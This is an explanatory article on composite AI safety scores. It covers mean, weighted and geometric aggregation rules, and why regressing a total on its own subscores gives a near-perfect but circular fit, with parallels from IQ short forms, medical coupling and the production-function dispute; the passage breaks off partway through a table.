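# Composite AI safety scores and the circular regressions that explain them by their own subscores

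## Composite safety scores and the regressions run on them

A composite safety score is a single number that summarises how an AI system did on several tests of safe behaviour. Each test, or each group of tests on one theme, yields a *subscore*, and a formula called the *aggregation rule* combines the subscores into the total. Public leaderboards rank language models by such totals, and readers often want to know which subscore matters most. They can look for an answer by running a regression, a statistical method that relates an outcome to factors that might account for it, with the total as the outcome and the subscores as the factors. The fit is almost perfect because the total is calculated from the subscores alone. People disagree about what, if anything, such a fit can show.

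The demand for a single safety score comes mostly from people who have to choose a model. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) notes that a developer picking a model to run an agent, a system that acts through software tools, may compare the candidates on one such score. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) gives the example of a Norwegian public agency that wants to pilot a locally run model for public-service guidance. The agency must decide which candidate is safer under Norwegian rules and in the Norwegian language, and decide again whenever the models update. Organisations that answer to regulators also have uses for a single score. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) propose a composite risk score for risk registers, model audits, conformity checks and governance dashboards. They argue that an engineer cannot tell from broad legal tiers such as "high risk" whether hallucination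 in a chatbot is more dangerous than drift in a recommender system.

A single number also hides disagreement among the tests behind it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared three agent benchmarks (R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm) on the same 18 models and found that they ranked the models differently. Some evaluators therefore don't publish an overall score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, lists each benchmark's results separately. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7 percent on chemical misuse, 6.2 percent on biological misuse and 8.0 percent on reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. The reward hacking figure is itself a mean over 25 scenarios. Almost every published safety figure is a composite at some level, so evaluators have to choose how far to aggregate.

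### Three ways to add up

Suppose Model A scores 90, 80 and 30 on three safety tests, and Model B scores 62 on all three. Which model is safer overall depends on how the scores are combined.

| Aggregation rule | Model A (90, 80, 30) | Model B (62, 62, 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66.7 | 62 |
| Weighted mean (a quarter, a quarter, a half) | 57.5 | 62 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 62 |

A composite score can be the *mean* of its subscores. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, computes its Risk Index this way. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover help with dual-use biology, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), overconfidence, lying under pressure, strategic deception and harmful actions in text games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best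 average in late 2025, at 33.6. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), from Alibaba's Yuvion Team, also uses simple averages for its safety totals and offers them as summary indicators for comparing models. One variant leaves out a category.

A *weighted mean* multiplies each subscore by a share before adding them, so that some tests count for more. One example is the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, launched on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index uses five evaluations to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. It averages the two rates because a model that refused everything would come top if only refusals counted. Refusal gets the heavier weight because nearly everybody condemns the harms covered. For its separate capability index, Artificial Analysis (2026) published every weight, from 15 percent for the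 largest components to 5 percent for the smallest.

The *geometric mean* multiplies the subscores and takes the cube root if there are three, or the fourth root if there are four. It penalizes uneven subscores. Model A leads Model B on the plain mean but trails it on the geometric mean, because its subscore of 30 lowers the product. A single zero makes the total zero, which suits a designer who believes that strength elsewhere can't make up for complete failure on one test. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) offers a four-part total of this kind to readers who want one number.

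None of these rules tests whether the subscores belong in the same composite. The "Composite Safety" figure in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) covers ten models and combines measures of how they behave with measures of how much their developers disclose. The paper plays down the ranking because it mixes these two kinds of measure. In addition, 13 of the 70 cells in the underlying table are estimates.

### From benchmark results to a total

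EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, a page last updated in the first quarter of 2026, shows the whole path on a small scale. The project ranks 17 language models, on data it labels preliminary, by an index with equal weights. One of the 17 is V4 Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and EuroSafeAI's *deepseek v4 flash*, the certificate page for that model, gives its subscores before rounding:

- 48.2 for human rights alignment, which covers matters such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination;
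- 96.2 for resistance to sociopolitical harms such as propaganda and surveillance;
- 67.5 for anti-authoritarian alignment.

V4 Flash's three subscores add up to 212.0. Their average is 70.7, which the leaderboard shows as an overall score of 71. That earns V4 Flash a B, the grade for scores from 65 to 79. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets the only A, with subscores of 74, 100 and 68 and an overall score of 81.

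EuroSafeAI describes its index as an equal weighting of four dimensions, but each of the 17 totals equals the rounded mean of the three displayed subscores. The fourth dimension, resistance to historical revisionism, is listed as "undefined" on the V4 Flash certificate.

A larger gap between formula and totals appears in a score for reliability, which is related to safety. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Salla, Saravanan and Kota, 2026) scores ten open models on calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness to altered inputs, and the ability to signal uncertainty when wrong. Each subscore is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the total is their plain mean. Calibration is scaled against the worst error in the group, so the worst model always gets 0, and a different set of models could change every calibration subscore. Seven of the ten printed totals follow the formula,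 but the bottom three do not. Falcon-7B, for example, has subscores of 0.00, 0.51 and 0.41, which average 0.31, but its printed total is 0.52. The paper also reports that the top three and bottom three models kept their order under two other sets of weights, but this tests the ranking and does not explain the mismatch.

### What a regression reports

Linear regression finds the straight-line formula that best predicts an outcome from one or more other measurements, the *predictors*. EuroSafeAI's table is small enough to show the working. Take the total as the outcome and, to begin with, the human rights subscore as the only predictor. The best line through the 17 models is

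predicted total = 41.7 + 0.54 × human rights subscore.

The best straight line is the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between predicted and actual totals over the 17 models. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a human rights subscore of 71, the line predicts about 80, and the actual total is 79. The prediction is much worse for xAI's Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, about 69 against an actual total of 60, because that model has by far the lowest score on sociopolitical harm, and the line is not based on that score.

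The 0.54 is a *coefficient*, the difference in the predicted outcome for a one-point difference in the predictor. It is larger than the one third that the human rights subscore contributes under EuroSafeAI's rule because models that do well on human rights also tend to do well on sociopolitical harm. With only one predictor, the coefficient includes part of the other subscore's contribution. In a regression with several predictors, each coefficient describes the difference for one point on that predictor among systems that have the same values on all the others.

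*R-squared* measures the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors account for, from 0 to 1, where 1 means every prediction is exact. Without a predictor, the best single guess for every model is the average total, 71.5, and the squared errors from that guess add up to 420. With the human rights line, they add up to 150. The line reduces the sum by 270, or 64 percent, so R-squared is 0.64.

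Neither the coefficient nor the R-squared measures causation. Both can be high because the predictor causes the outcome, the outcome causes the predictor, a third factor causes both, or the outcome includes the predictor as a component.

### Two meanings of "drives"

An evaluator with this table might run the same regression on each subscore. Human rights alignment alone gives an R-squared of 0.64, resistance to sociopolitical harm gives 0.79, and anti-authoritarian alignment gives 0.18. The evaluator would naturally conclude that resistance to sociopolitical harm drives AI safety. Whether that is right depends on which of two easily confused meanings "drives" has.

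No regression is needed to find how EuroSafeAI's total responds to a change in a subscore, since the formula adds a third of a point to the total for each point on any of the three subscores. Under a geometric mean, the effect varies with the model. For Model A, one more point on the test where it scored 30 adds about 0.7 to the total, and one more on the test where it scored 90 adds about 0.2. The three R-squared values do help show which subscore does most to spread the totals apart, though only for the particular models on the index. The 17 models range from 68 to 100 on sociopolitical harm but only from 62 to 71 on anti-authoritarian alignment, so under equal weights the second contributes much less to the ranking.

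On the other reading, the question is what makes one AI system less likely than another to do harm in the world. Possible causes include the training data, the kind of safety training, the size of the model and the filters around it. An answer would let someone predict what happens when a developer changes one of these things. If a developer trains a model to refuse more requests for propaganda and its sociopolitical subscore rises by 12 points, EuroSafeAI's formula raises the total by 4. The total would rise by the same amount whether or not the model had also become less willing to help a fraudster or did less damage once the public was using it, so those questions remain open.

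People confuse the two readings largely because "safety" can mean both a column in a table and a property people care about. "Sociopolitical harm resistance drives the safety score" may be a fair description of the column. Without the word "score", the sentence becomes a claim about the property, which a developer might use to decide where to spend a training budget.

### Computed and judged totals

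Every total so far is *computed* from the subscores by a formula, so anyone who has the subscores and the formula can reproduce it. A total can also be *judged*, meaning that an evaluator, either a person or a trained model, looks at the evidence and gives an overall verdict directly. The evaluator may also score separate criteria, but the verdict isn't calculated from them. For example, a reviewer might give a system 7 for honesty, 8 for privacy and 3 for resistance to misuse, then give it 4 overall instead of the mean of 6 because the misuse was grave.

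A total is computed if it is calculated from the subscores, even if the subscores are themselves judgements. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of 26 small language models, uses an automated judge to score each response 0, 0.5 or 1, then ranks the models by their mean scores. These means are computed totals, although each response's score is a judgement. Published scorecards do not always make this clear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for instance, prints grades for six domains beside an overall grade for each company, and a reader has to find out how the overall grade was produced to know whether it was computed.

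There are four views on how to interpret a regression of a safety total on its own subscores. The first is that analysts should discard the fit, because the arithmetic guaranteed it before anyone tested a model. The second is that the regression is a useful check on the index, because it can show whether the subscores count for as much as the designers intended. The third is that the fit reflects a single underlying trait, because some systems are safer than others across the board and their subscores rise and fall together. The fourth is that the problem disappears with learned evaluators, because a trained model that gives its own overall verdict has not computed it from the subscores, so a regression can show what influences the verdict.

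## Why a total regressed on its own parts fits almost perfectly

A regression is *circular* if its outcome is calculated from its predictors by a formula. The four views differ on what the near-perfect fit of such a regression means, but not on the algebra behind it, which can be worked out without data about AI systems.

### With all of the subscores

Suppose an index has k subscores, x₁ to xₖ, and its total T is their weighted sum:

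T = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

In EuroSafeAI's index, k is 3 and each weight is one third. Suppose an analyst who doesn't know the weights regresses T on all k subscores. Predictions made with the weights w₁ to wₖ equal the total exactly, so their sum of squared errors is zero, the smallest possible. The regression therefore returns those weights as its coefficients, with an intercept of zero and an R-squared of 1.

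The regression recovers the index's weights only if the index covers more systems than it has subscores and no subscore is an exact linear combination of the others. If either condition fails, the fit is still perfect, but many sets of coefficients achieve it and the software returns just one of them.

The argument holds whatever the subscores measure. Someone could average the number of letters in a model's name, the day of the month it came out and the last digit of its parameter count, and call the result a safety score. A regression of that score on its three parts would also have an R-squared of 1, and a coefficient of one third on each part.

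An exact fit also leaves nothing for any other predictor to explain. Suppose the analyst adds the computing power used to train each model. Its coefficient will be zero even if extra training raised every subscore, because the subscores already account for the total. A reader could easily take that zero as evidence that training does not affect safety.

### With some of the subscores

An analyst may have only some of the subscores, or may drop a few to simplify the model. The fit then depends on how strongly the subscores correlate. A correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. With a single predictor, R-squared is the square of that predictor's correlation with the total.

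The simplest case has k subscores with equal weights and equal variances, where each pair has the same correlation, r. Set every variance to 1 and let T be the plain sum, since dividing by k changes no correlation. The variance of a sum, as Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, set out, is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every pair, counted in both directions. Here that means k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of r:

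variance of T = k[1 + (k − 1)r].

The analyst has m of the k subscores. Nothing distinguishes one from another, so the best prediction weights them equally, and the regression comes down to predicting T from their sum, S. By the same rule,

variance of S = m[1 + (m − 1)r].

Each subscore in S has a covariance of 1 with itself and r with each of the other k − 1 subscores, and all of these are in T. Adding up over the m subscores gives

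covariance of S and T = m[1 + (k − 1)r].

R-squared is the square of this covariance divided by the product of the two variances. After cancelling,

R-squared = (m/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r] / [1 + (m − 1)r].

With three subscores out of six and a correlation of 0.5, for example, R-squared is 0.5 × 3.5 / 2, or 0.875. The table gives the values for an index with six parts.

| Subscores in the regression | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
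|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When r is 0, the subscores are uncorrelated and R-squared is m/k. All of that fit is *part-whole overlap*, the association that exists because the total contains the subscore. Evans (2021), in *Subscale/total correlations*, checked this case by simulating 5,000 people who gave random answers to a psychological questionnaire with twelve items in three groups of four. The correlations between the three group scores were about zero, but each group score correlated with the total at 0.57 to 0.59. The formula predicts the square root of 4/12, or 0.577.

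The fit rises toward the right of the table because each subscore also carries information about the ones left out. At a correlation of 0.8, half of the subscores account for 96 percent of the variation in the total. An analyst who sees only the 0.96 can't tell how much of it comes from overlap and how much from correlation. The bottom row is the same in every column, so a regression on all the subscores can't be used to tell whether they are related.

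Intelligence tests show the same pattern. The full-scale IQ in the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale combines ten core subtests, but psychologists often give only a few of them to save time and estimate the total. In *The Development of a Short Form of the Indonesian Version*, Suwartono, Hendriks and colleagues (2023) regressed the full-scale IQs of 1,745 people on 13 different selections of two to seven subtests, nearly all of which were parts of the total. R-squared, adjusted for the number of predictors, ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. With r at one third, the formula gives 0.60 for two parts out of ten and 0.93 for seven, so overlap and a moderate correlation are enough to produce that range.

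The regression suited its purpose, because the psychologists wanted to estimate from a few subtests a total whose composition they already knew. But its coefficients would mislead anyone who read them as a ranking of abilities. In the study's recommended four-subtest version, a point on Information adds 1.54 to the estimated IQ and a point on Arithmetic adds 1.08, although all ten core subtests count equally towards the real total. The coefficients differ because some subtests better predict scores on the six omitted ones.

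Searching for the best few predictors has little point here. Miller, Streiner and Goldberg (1996), in *Short, Shorter, Shortest*, tried every possible combination of subtests from an earlier edition of the Wechsler scale on more than 1,000 people. The three best combinations and the single worst all estimated full-scale IQ accurately, and they concluded that a statistical search for the best short form is "largely futile". An analyst looking for the three subscores that best explain a safety index would face the same problem. If the subscores correlate strongly, many sets of three will do almost equally well, and small chance differences in which AI models are included will decide which set comes out best.

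### Rounding and geometric means

Published totals rarely give an R-squared of exactly 1 because publishers round them, but rounding lowers it only slightly. Rounding the mean of three whole-number subscores, as EuroSafeAI does, can move a total by at most a third of a point. Even if it moved all 17 totals that far, the squared errors would add up to only 1.9, while the totals' squared deviations from their mean add up to 420. A regression of the totals on the three subscores must therefore have an R-squared above 0.995.

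A geometric mean isn't a weighted sum, so a straight-line formula can't reproduce it exactly. It comes close as long as the subscores don't vary much relative to their level, since any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short stretch. For a rough idea of the loss, suppose the k subscores are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Let c be the standard deviation of each subscore (its typical distance from the average) as a fraction of that average. A linear regression of the geometric mean on all k subscores then has

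R-squared = k[(1 + c²)^(1/k) − 1] / c².

For three subscores, this gives an R-squared of 0.997 if c is 0.1, 0.987 if c is 0.2 and 0.93 if c is 0.5. The fit can be much worse if some systems score zero on a test, since their total is then zero too. If there are no zeros, regressing the logarithm of the total on the logarithms of the subscores brings R-squared back to 1.

These small losses can make a circular regression harder to recognise. R, a common statistical language, displays the warning "essentially perfect fit" when the errors are practically zero. With rounded totals, the warning doesn't appear, and an R-squared of 0.997 looks like a strong empirical result with a little measurement noise.

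### Why the usual checks miss it

*Cross-validation*, in which analysts fit a regression to part of the data and test it on the rest, would not expose this circularity. Analysts normally use it to catch overfitting, where a regression learns accidents of its sample that don't recur elsewhere. But the publisher applied the same aggregation rule to every system, so coefficients learned from ten of EuroSafeAI's models would predict the totals of the other seven almost exactly.

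A study of drinking water shows how convincing the result can look. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Assessment and Prediction of Groundwater Drinking Quality*, collected 129 groundwater samples in southwestern Tibet and computed a quality index for each as a weighted sum of twelve measurements, such as hardness, nitrate and fluoride. They then trained three kinds of model on 82 percent of the samples to predict the index from the same twelve measurements, and tested them on the other 18 percent. Plain linear regression had an R-squared of 0.99, an error of about zero and what the paper calls "strong stability". It beat the two more elaborate methods because the index is itself linear for these samples. The formula for acidity changes direction at a pH of 7, but no sample was below 7. The model saves no work, since anyone with the twelve measurements can calculate the index directly.

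Machine learning researchers call this a form of data leakage, which means that information about the outcome has entered the predictors. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) warns that when the target was built from the features, high cross-validated accuracy can make a model seem acceptable. In a medical example from the documentation for *bioLeak* (2026), an R package, adding one predictor derived from the outcome raised the cross-validated score from 0.54 to 0.92, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. The data was split into training and test sets the same way both times.

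*Adjusted R-squared* is meant for a different problem. Every extra predictor raises ordinary R-squared a little by chance, and the adjusted version subtracts a penalty for this. With n cases and p predictors,

adjusted R-squared = 1 − (1 − R-squared) × (n − 1)/(n − p − 1).

If R-squared is 1, the penalty multiplies zero and the adjusted figure is also 1.

Feature-importance plots rank predictors by how much they contribute to a model's predictions. Many use SHAP, which divides each prediction among the predictors. For a linear model with independent predictors, SHAP gives each subscore a share equal to its weight times the difference between the system's subscore and the average. The plot shows the typical size of these shares, so a subscore can rank first because it has a large weight or because it varies widely across systems. A plot for the index built from name lengths and release dates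 would look just as orderly.

A mediocre fit doesn't rule out circularity. *Integrated GIS-machine learning approach to irrigation water quality assessment in coastal aquifers* (2026) used SHAP to pick the five most predictive of eleven water measurements, then trained models on those five to predict six irrigation indices. One of the indices, the magnesium ratio, is calculated directly from the measured ions, as magnesium's share of magnesium and calcium together. Even so, a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, reached an R-squared of only 0.73 on it in validation. The fit can fall short because decision trees approximate a ratio in steps, and because a selection of five inputs can omit one that the formula needs.

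*False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) introduces a check that does look for the identity. It starts from the prediction of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors define sepsis partly by a rise in an organ-failure score, which depends on thresholds for measurements such as creatinine in the blood. A review of 22 machine-learning studies found that all but one took their sepsis labels from the official rules. Their datasets also contained the measurements those rules use, so a model could reach near-perfect accuracy by rediscovering the definition.

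Hagmann and Riezler's test fits a flexible model, a sum of one curve per predictor, to every possible subset of the predictors. It then searches for the simplest subset whose fit is close to 1, adds all the other predictors, and checks whether their curves go flat, meaning that they contribute nothing. If both conditions hold, the subset probably defines the outcome. When they ran the test on organ scores for the liver and kidneys, it recovered the official definitions, and every other clinical measurement dropped out, including ones that might have given doctors new information.

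For safety scores, the flat curves are stronger evidence of circularity than a high R-squared, which a good theory could also produce. It would be odd for a real cause of safety to make every other plausible cause irrelevant. But the test needs a lot of data. Hagmann and Riezler's patent example had 425,065 observations, whereas a safety index may cover nine companies or 17 models. For a published index, it is quicker to read how the publisher computes the total.

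### Removing the part from the whole

An analyst who wants to know whether one subscore goes along with the others can take it out of the total first. The *part-rest correlation* is the correlation between a subscore and the total of the remaining subscores. If T is a sum and x is one of its parts, already multiplied by its weight, the analyst can calculate it without going back to the individual scores:

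part-rest correlation = (r_xT × s_T − s_x) / √(s_T² + s_x² − 2 × r_xT × s_T × s_x),

where r_xT is the ordinary correlation between the part and the total, and s_x and s_T are their standard deviations. In the numerator, subtracting s_x takes out the part's association with itself.

For six equal, uncorrelated parts, each part's correlation with the total is 0.41, while its correlation with the sum of the other parts (the part-rest correlation) is 0. If the parts correlate with each other at 0.5, the two figures are 0.76 and 0.65, and at 0.8 they are 0.91 and 0.87. So the correction matters most when the parts are weakly correlated.

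The method comes from educational testing. Test designers have long judged a question by whether the people who get it right also do well on the whole test, which includes that question. Richardson's *Notes on the Rationale of Item Analysis* (1936) gave the formula for tests with questions of equal difficulty. A question's correlation with the test is the sum of its correlations with all the questions, divided by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between questions. The first sum includes the question's correlation with itself, which is always 1. Henrysson's *Correction of item-total correlations in item analysis* (1963) is about removing the excess correlation this creates.

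The psychologist Edward Cureton objected in 1966 that simply leaving the question out means comparing each question with a different total, and that each of these totals covers a shorter test than the one people take. His alternative, in essence, keeps the total at full length and removes only the variation that the question doesn't share with the others. For six parts that correlate at 0.5, a correction of this kind differs from simple removal by only about 0.01. For three parts, it gives a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.58 for removal.

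The objection is stronger for safety indices than these numbers suggest, because the parts of an index are much less interchangeable than questions on an arithmetic test. If an analyst removes resistance to misuse from a three-part index, the remainder might mostly measure honesty. A low part-rest correlation would then show that resistance to misuse and honesty differ, not that either is a poor measure of safety.

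Corrections of this sort are routine for single questions. Lertap's *Part-whole inflation*, a help page for a test-analysis program, explains that the program applies Cureton's formula automatically and that inflation is most noticeable in tests of about 30 questions or fewer. Most safety indices have between three and ten parts, so by that standard they are very short tests. For groups of questions, however, psychologists usually report the uncorrected correlation with the total. Evans, who followed this custom for years, could find no good reason for it and suspects it survived because a popular statistics program made only the single-question correction easy.

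Even when its parts are closely related, a total shares measurement error with each part as well as the quality they both measure. If a model happens to get an easy set of prompts on one benchmark, its subscore goes up, and so does the total that includes it. *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* makes this point about IQ tests and corrects for the shared error using a method based on a formula that Levy published in 1967. Girard and Christensen, in *Clarifying problems and offering solutions for correlated error* (2008), found that researchers had misapplied Levy's formula and overcorrected, making short tests look worse than they were.

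Testing twice avoids the need for a formula. Suwartono and colleagues gave 20 new people the four recommended subtests in one session and the full IQ test in another, 27 to 50 days later, so a person's luck on the day of the short test could not raise both the estimated and the actual IQ. The two had a rank correlation of 0.89. An evaluator could do the same with an AI system by running the benchmarks again with fresh prompts and comparing a subscore from one run with the total from the other. That would remove the shared luck, but the total would still contain a version of the same benchmark.

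### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and has six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. Seven experts read the evidence on 37 indicators and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about. The institute averages the experts' grades into a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores into the overall score.

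The overall score is therefore a computed total, and regressing it on the domains is circular. The domain grades, however, are judgements. The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each expert decides which matter most. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential. No formula connects the 37 indicators to the domain grades, so regressing the grades on the indicators would not guarantee a close fit.

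The institute has not published a regression of its scores. The calculations below are not the institute's, but they use its published letter grades, converted to numbers on its scale, where B+ is 3.3, B is 3.0, B− is 2.7 and so on down to 0 for an F.

| Company | Mean of the six letter grades | Published overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 |
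| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Every company's published score is higher than the mean of its letter grades, apparently because the institute rounds down when it turns a score into a letter. Anthropic's 2.66, for instance, earns a C+, worth 2.3, although it is only 0.04 short of a B−. An F can stand for any score below 0.7, which is how Mistral has an overall score of 0.33 with five Fs and a D−.

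Despite this loss of detail, a regression of the overall score on the mean of the six letters has an R-squared of 0.9955. The line is

predicted overall score = 0.26 + 0.94 × mean of the letters.

The regression passes the usual checks. Adjusted R-squared is 0.995. When each company in turn is left out and predicted from the other eight, R-squared is still 0.993, and the largest miss, for Google DeepMind, is 0.11 of a grade point. The result also replicates on the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from December 2025, which covered eight companies and had a partly different panel. The same calculation on its grades gives 0.995. The regression passes each check because the institute averaged the domains in the same way for every company in both editions.

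An analyst would be more likely to enter the six domains as separate predictors. The fit would be at least as good, because the plain mean is one of the combinations the regression can choose. But the regression would also have seven numbers to adjust (six coefficients and an intercept) to fit nine companies. Even six columns of random numbers, unrelated to the total, would be expected to give an R-squared of 6/8, or 0.75. If the scores follow a bell curve, random predictors would exceed 0.9 about 27 percent of the time.

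Examining each domain separately avoids that problem. The next table shows the squared correlation of each domain grade with the mean of all six grades and with the mean of the other five.

| Domain | With all six domains | With the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Governance and Accountability | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Existential Safety | 0.90 | 0.87 |
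| Risk Assessment | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Current Harms | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Under the institute's rule, a company that improved its Information Sharing grade by one point and changed nothing else would raise its mean by 0.17. The regression behind the 98 percent figure in the first column predicts a rise of 0.88 for each extra point in that grade. Someone who read only that column might wrongly conclude that information sharing drives AI safety and accounts for 98 percent of it.

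The second column shows that overlap explains only a little of the 0.98. Companies with good grades for Information Sharing also have good grades in the other five domains. The same is true of larger parts of the index. The sum of the grades for Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Safety Frameworks has a squared correlation of 0.99 with the whole index, and so does the sum of the other three. These two halves share no domains, but their squared correlation with each other is still 0.95.

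Several things could produce such close agreement. Some companies may take more care in everything they do, or the experts' general impression of a company may influence all of its grades. The grades may also agree because the Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies publish or report in a survey, which it admits makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. A company that discloses little will get a low grade for Information Sharing, and it also gives the experts little to credit under Risk Assessment or Governance. In Risk Assessment, the institute says the companies below the top four offered "little of substance to assess".

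Current Harms depends less on disclosure, since it includes outside benchmarks of how models behave and reports of harm that has already happened. It also agrees least with the other domains. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C− there, well ahead of Meta's D−, although Meta has the higher overall score. Removing the domain from the mean also makes the most difference here, lowering the squared correlation from 0.67 to 0.55. The 0.55 is imprecise because there are only nine companies. If they are treated as a random sample, its usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.89.

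## The view that the fit is an artefact and should be discarded

A result supports an explanation only if it could have come out differently had the explanation been wrong. People who would discard the fit of a circular regression argue that it fails this test, because the fit would be just as close whether the subscores reflected careful training, model size or luck. Biologists, doctors and economists faced versions of this problem long before anyone scored AI systems. Their disputes provide the best support for this view and also show where it goes too far.

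### Shared terms in biology and medicine

In 1896, the statistician Karl Pearson warned biologists that if they divide two measurements by the same third one, the resulting ratios can correlate even if the original measurements are unrelated. He called this *spurious correlation*.

Suppose eight AI companies each had 8 or 12 security incidents last year, 8 or 12 complaints, and one or two million users, with each of the eight possible combinations occurring once. Incidents and complaints are then unrelated. But the four companies with one million users have 8 or 12 of each per million users, while the four with two million have 4 or 6. Smaller companies therefore tend to have higher rates of both, and the two rates correlate at 0.71. Pearson's approximation gives a correlation of 0.5 between two ratios with the same denominator when all three underlying measurements are unrelated and vary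 equally in proportion to their averages.

The correlation between the rates is real, and someone could use it to predict one from the other. But it does not show that incidents lead to complaints, because the number of users alone produces the pattern. The link is closer in a circular regression, because the outcome contains the predictors.

Medical researchers call the problem *mathematical coupling*. Archie, writing in the *Annals of Surgery* in 1981, described four types, in all of which one variable contains all or part of the other, directly or indirectly. A circular regression is an example of the most common type, in which a researcher calculates one variable by a formula that involves the other. Archie also warned that correctly applied statistics can hide the coupling and seem to confirm the wrong result. Cross-validation has this effect on a circular regression.

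*Volume and Outcome*, a letter to a medical journal, made this objection to a study of whether patients die more often at hospitals that perform few operations of a given kind. The study used records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, to estimate how many operations each hospital performed. Medicare volume and total volume correlated at 0.97, which the letter attributed to coupling, since the total includes the Medicare patients. The overlap is harmless if the Medicare figure is only used to estimate the total, just as a few subtests can be used to estimate a full IQ score. But the 0.97 would be misleading as evidence that hospitals with many older patients also attract many younger ones. To test that, the researchers would have to exclude the Medicare patients from the total.

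A dispute in stroke research shows that coupling does not always make a regression worthless. Researchers often regress a patient's recovery (the later score minus the early score) on the initial impairment (the maximum score minus the early score). Critics have called the relationship an artefact because the early score appears on both sides. A 2023 rebuttal, *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, points out that this regression is a rearrangement of the ordinary regression of later scores on early ones, and that the two slopes always add up to 1. A recovery slope of 0.67 is therefore the same finding as an ordinary slope of 0.33.

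It is a mistake to compare the recovery slope with zero, because if early scores had no bearing on later ones, the ordinary slope would be 0 and the recovery slope would be 1. An analyst who knows this can still learn from the data, because the patient's later score could have turned out high or low. The subscores, however, fully determine a composite safety score.

### The production-function dispute

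Economists have argued about a similar problem for decades. A *production function* is a formula for how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and capital, where capital means things like machines and buildings. The best-known version is the Cobb-Douglas function,

Q = A × Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ,

where Q is output, L is labour, K is capital, A is the level of technology and a is a number between 0 and 1. Regressions of output on labour and capital usually fit this formula very well. The estimated exponents also tend to match the shares of national income that go to wages and profits, and many economists took this as support for the theory that wages and profits reflect what labour and capital each add to production.

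Critics offered a simpler explanation. Nobody can add loaves to lorries, so economists measure output in money, as value added. By definition, value added is the sum of wages and profits:

Q = wL + rK,

where w is the average wage and r is the rate of profit on capital. This is an accounting identity, true of any economy whatever its technology. If the share of wages in output stays constant, calculus turns the identity into

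Q = B × Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ,

where a is now the wage share and B depends only on wages and profit rates. It looks just like the Cobb-Douglas function but contains no information about technology. Felipe and McCombie (2025), in *The Aggregate Production Function*, trace versions of this criticism back to the 1940s. They also cite the economist Herbert Simon, who calculated that a Cobb-Douglas function fitted to the identity would typically be off by less than 5 percent.

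The dispute became famous because of a paper that Robert Solow published in 1957 on economic growth in the United States from 1909 to 1949. Solow wanted to separate the effect of better technology from the effect of more capital. With q for output per worker, k for capital per worker and s for the share of profits in output, he calculated technical change for each year as

growth of A = growth of q − s × growth of k.

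He then chained the yearly figures into an index, A, divided output per worker by A, and regressed the logarithm of the result on the logarithm of capital per worker. The regression has an R-squared of 0.977 and a slope of 0.353 once an error in the original data is corrected.

The definition of A nearly guarantees this result. It implies that q/A's growth rate each year is the profit share, s, times the growth rate of k. That share stayed close to 0.35 throughout, so q/A had to be roughly proportional to k raised to the power of 0.35.

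In *Laws of Production and Laws of Algebra* (1974), the economist Anwar Shaikh demonstrated the point with invented yearly figures for an economy. Plotted as output per worker against capital per worker, the figures spell the word HUMBUG. The only real numbers were the American profit shares. Solow's method gave a slope of 0.34 and an R-squared of 0.993. The table shows five of the years, using data from Shaikh's expanded version of the paper.

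| Year | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Index A | Output divided by A | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1917 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1920 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
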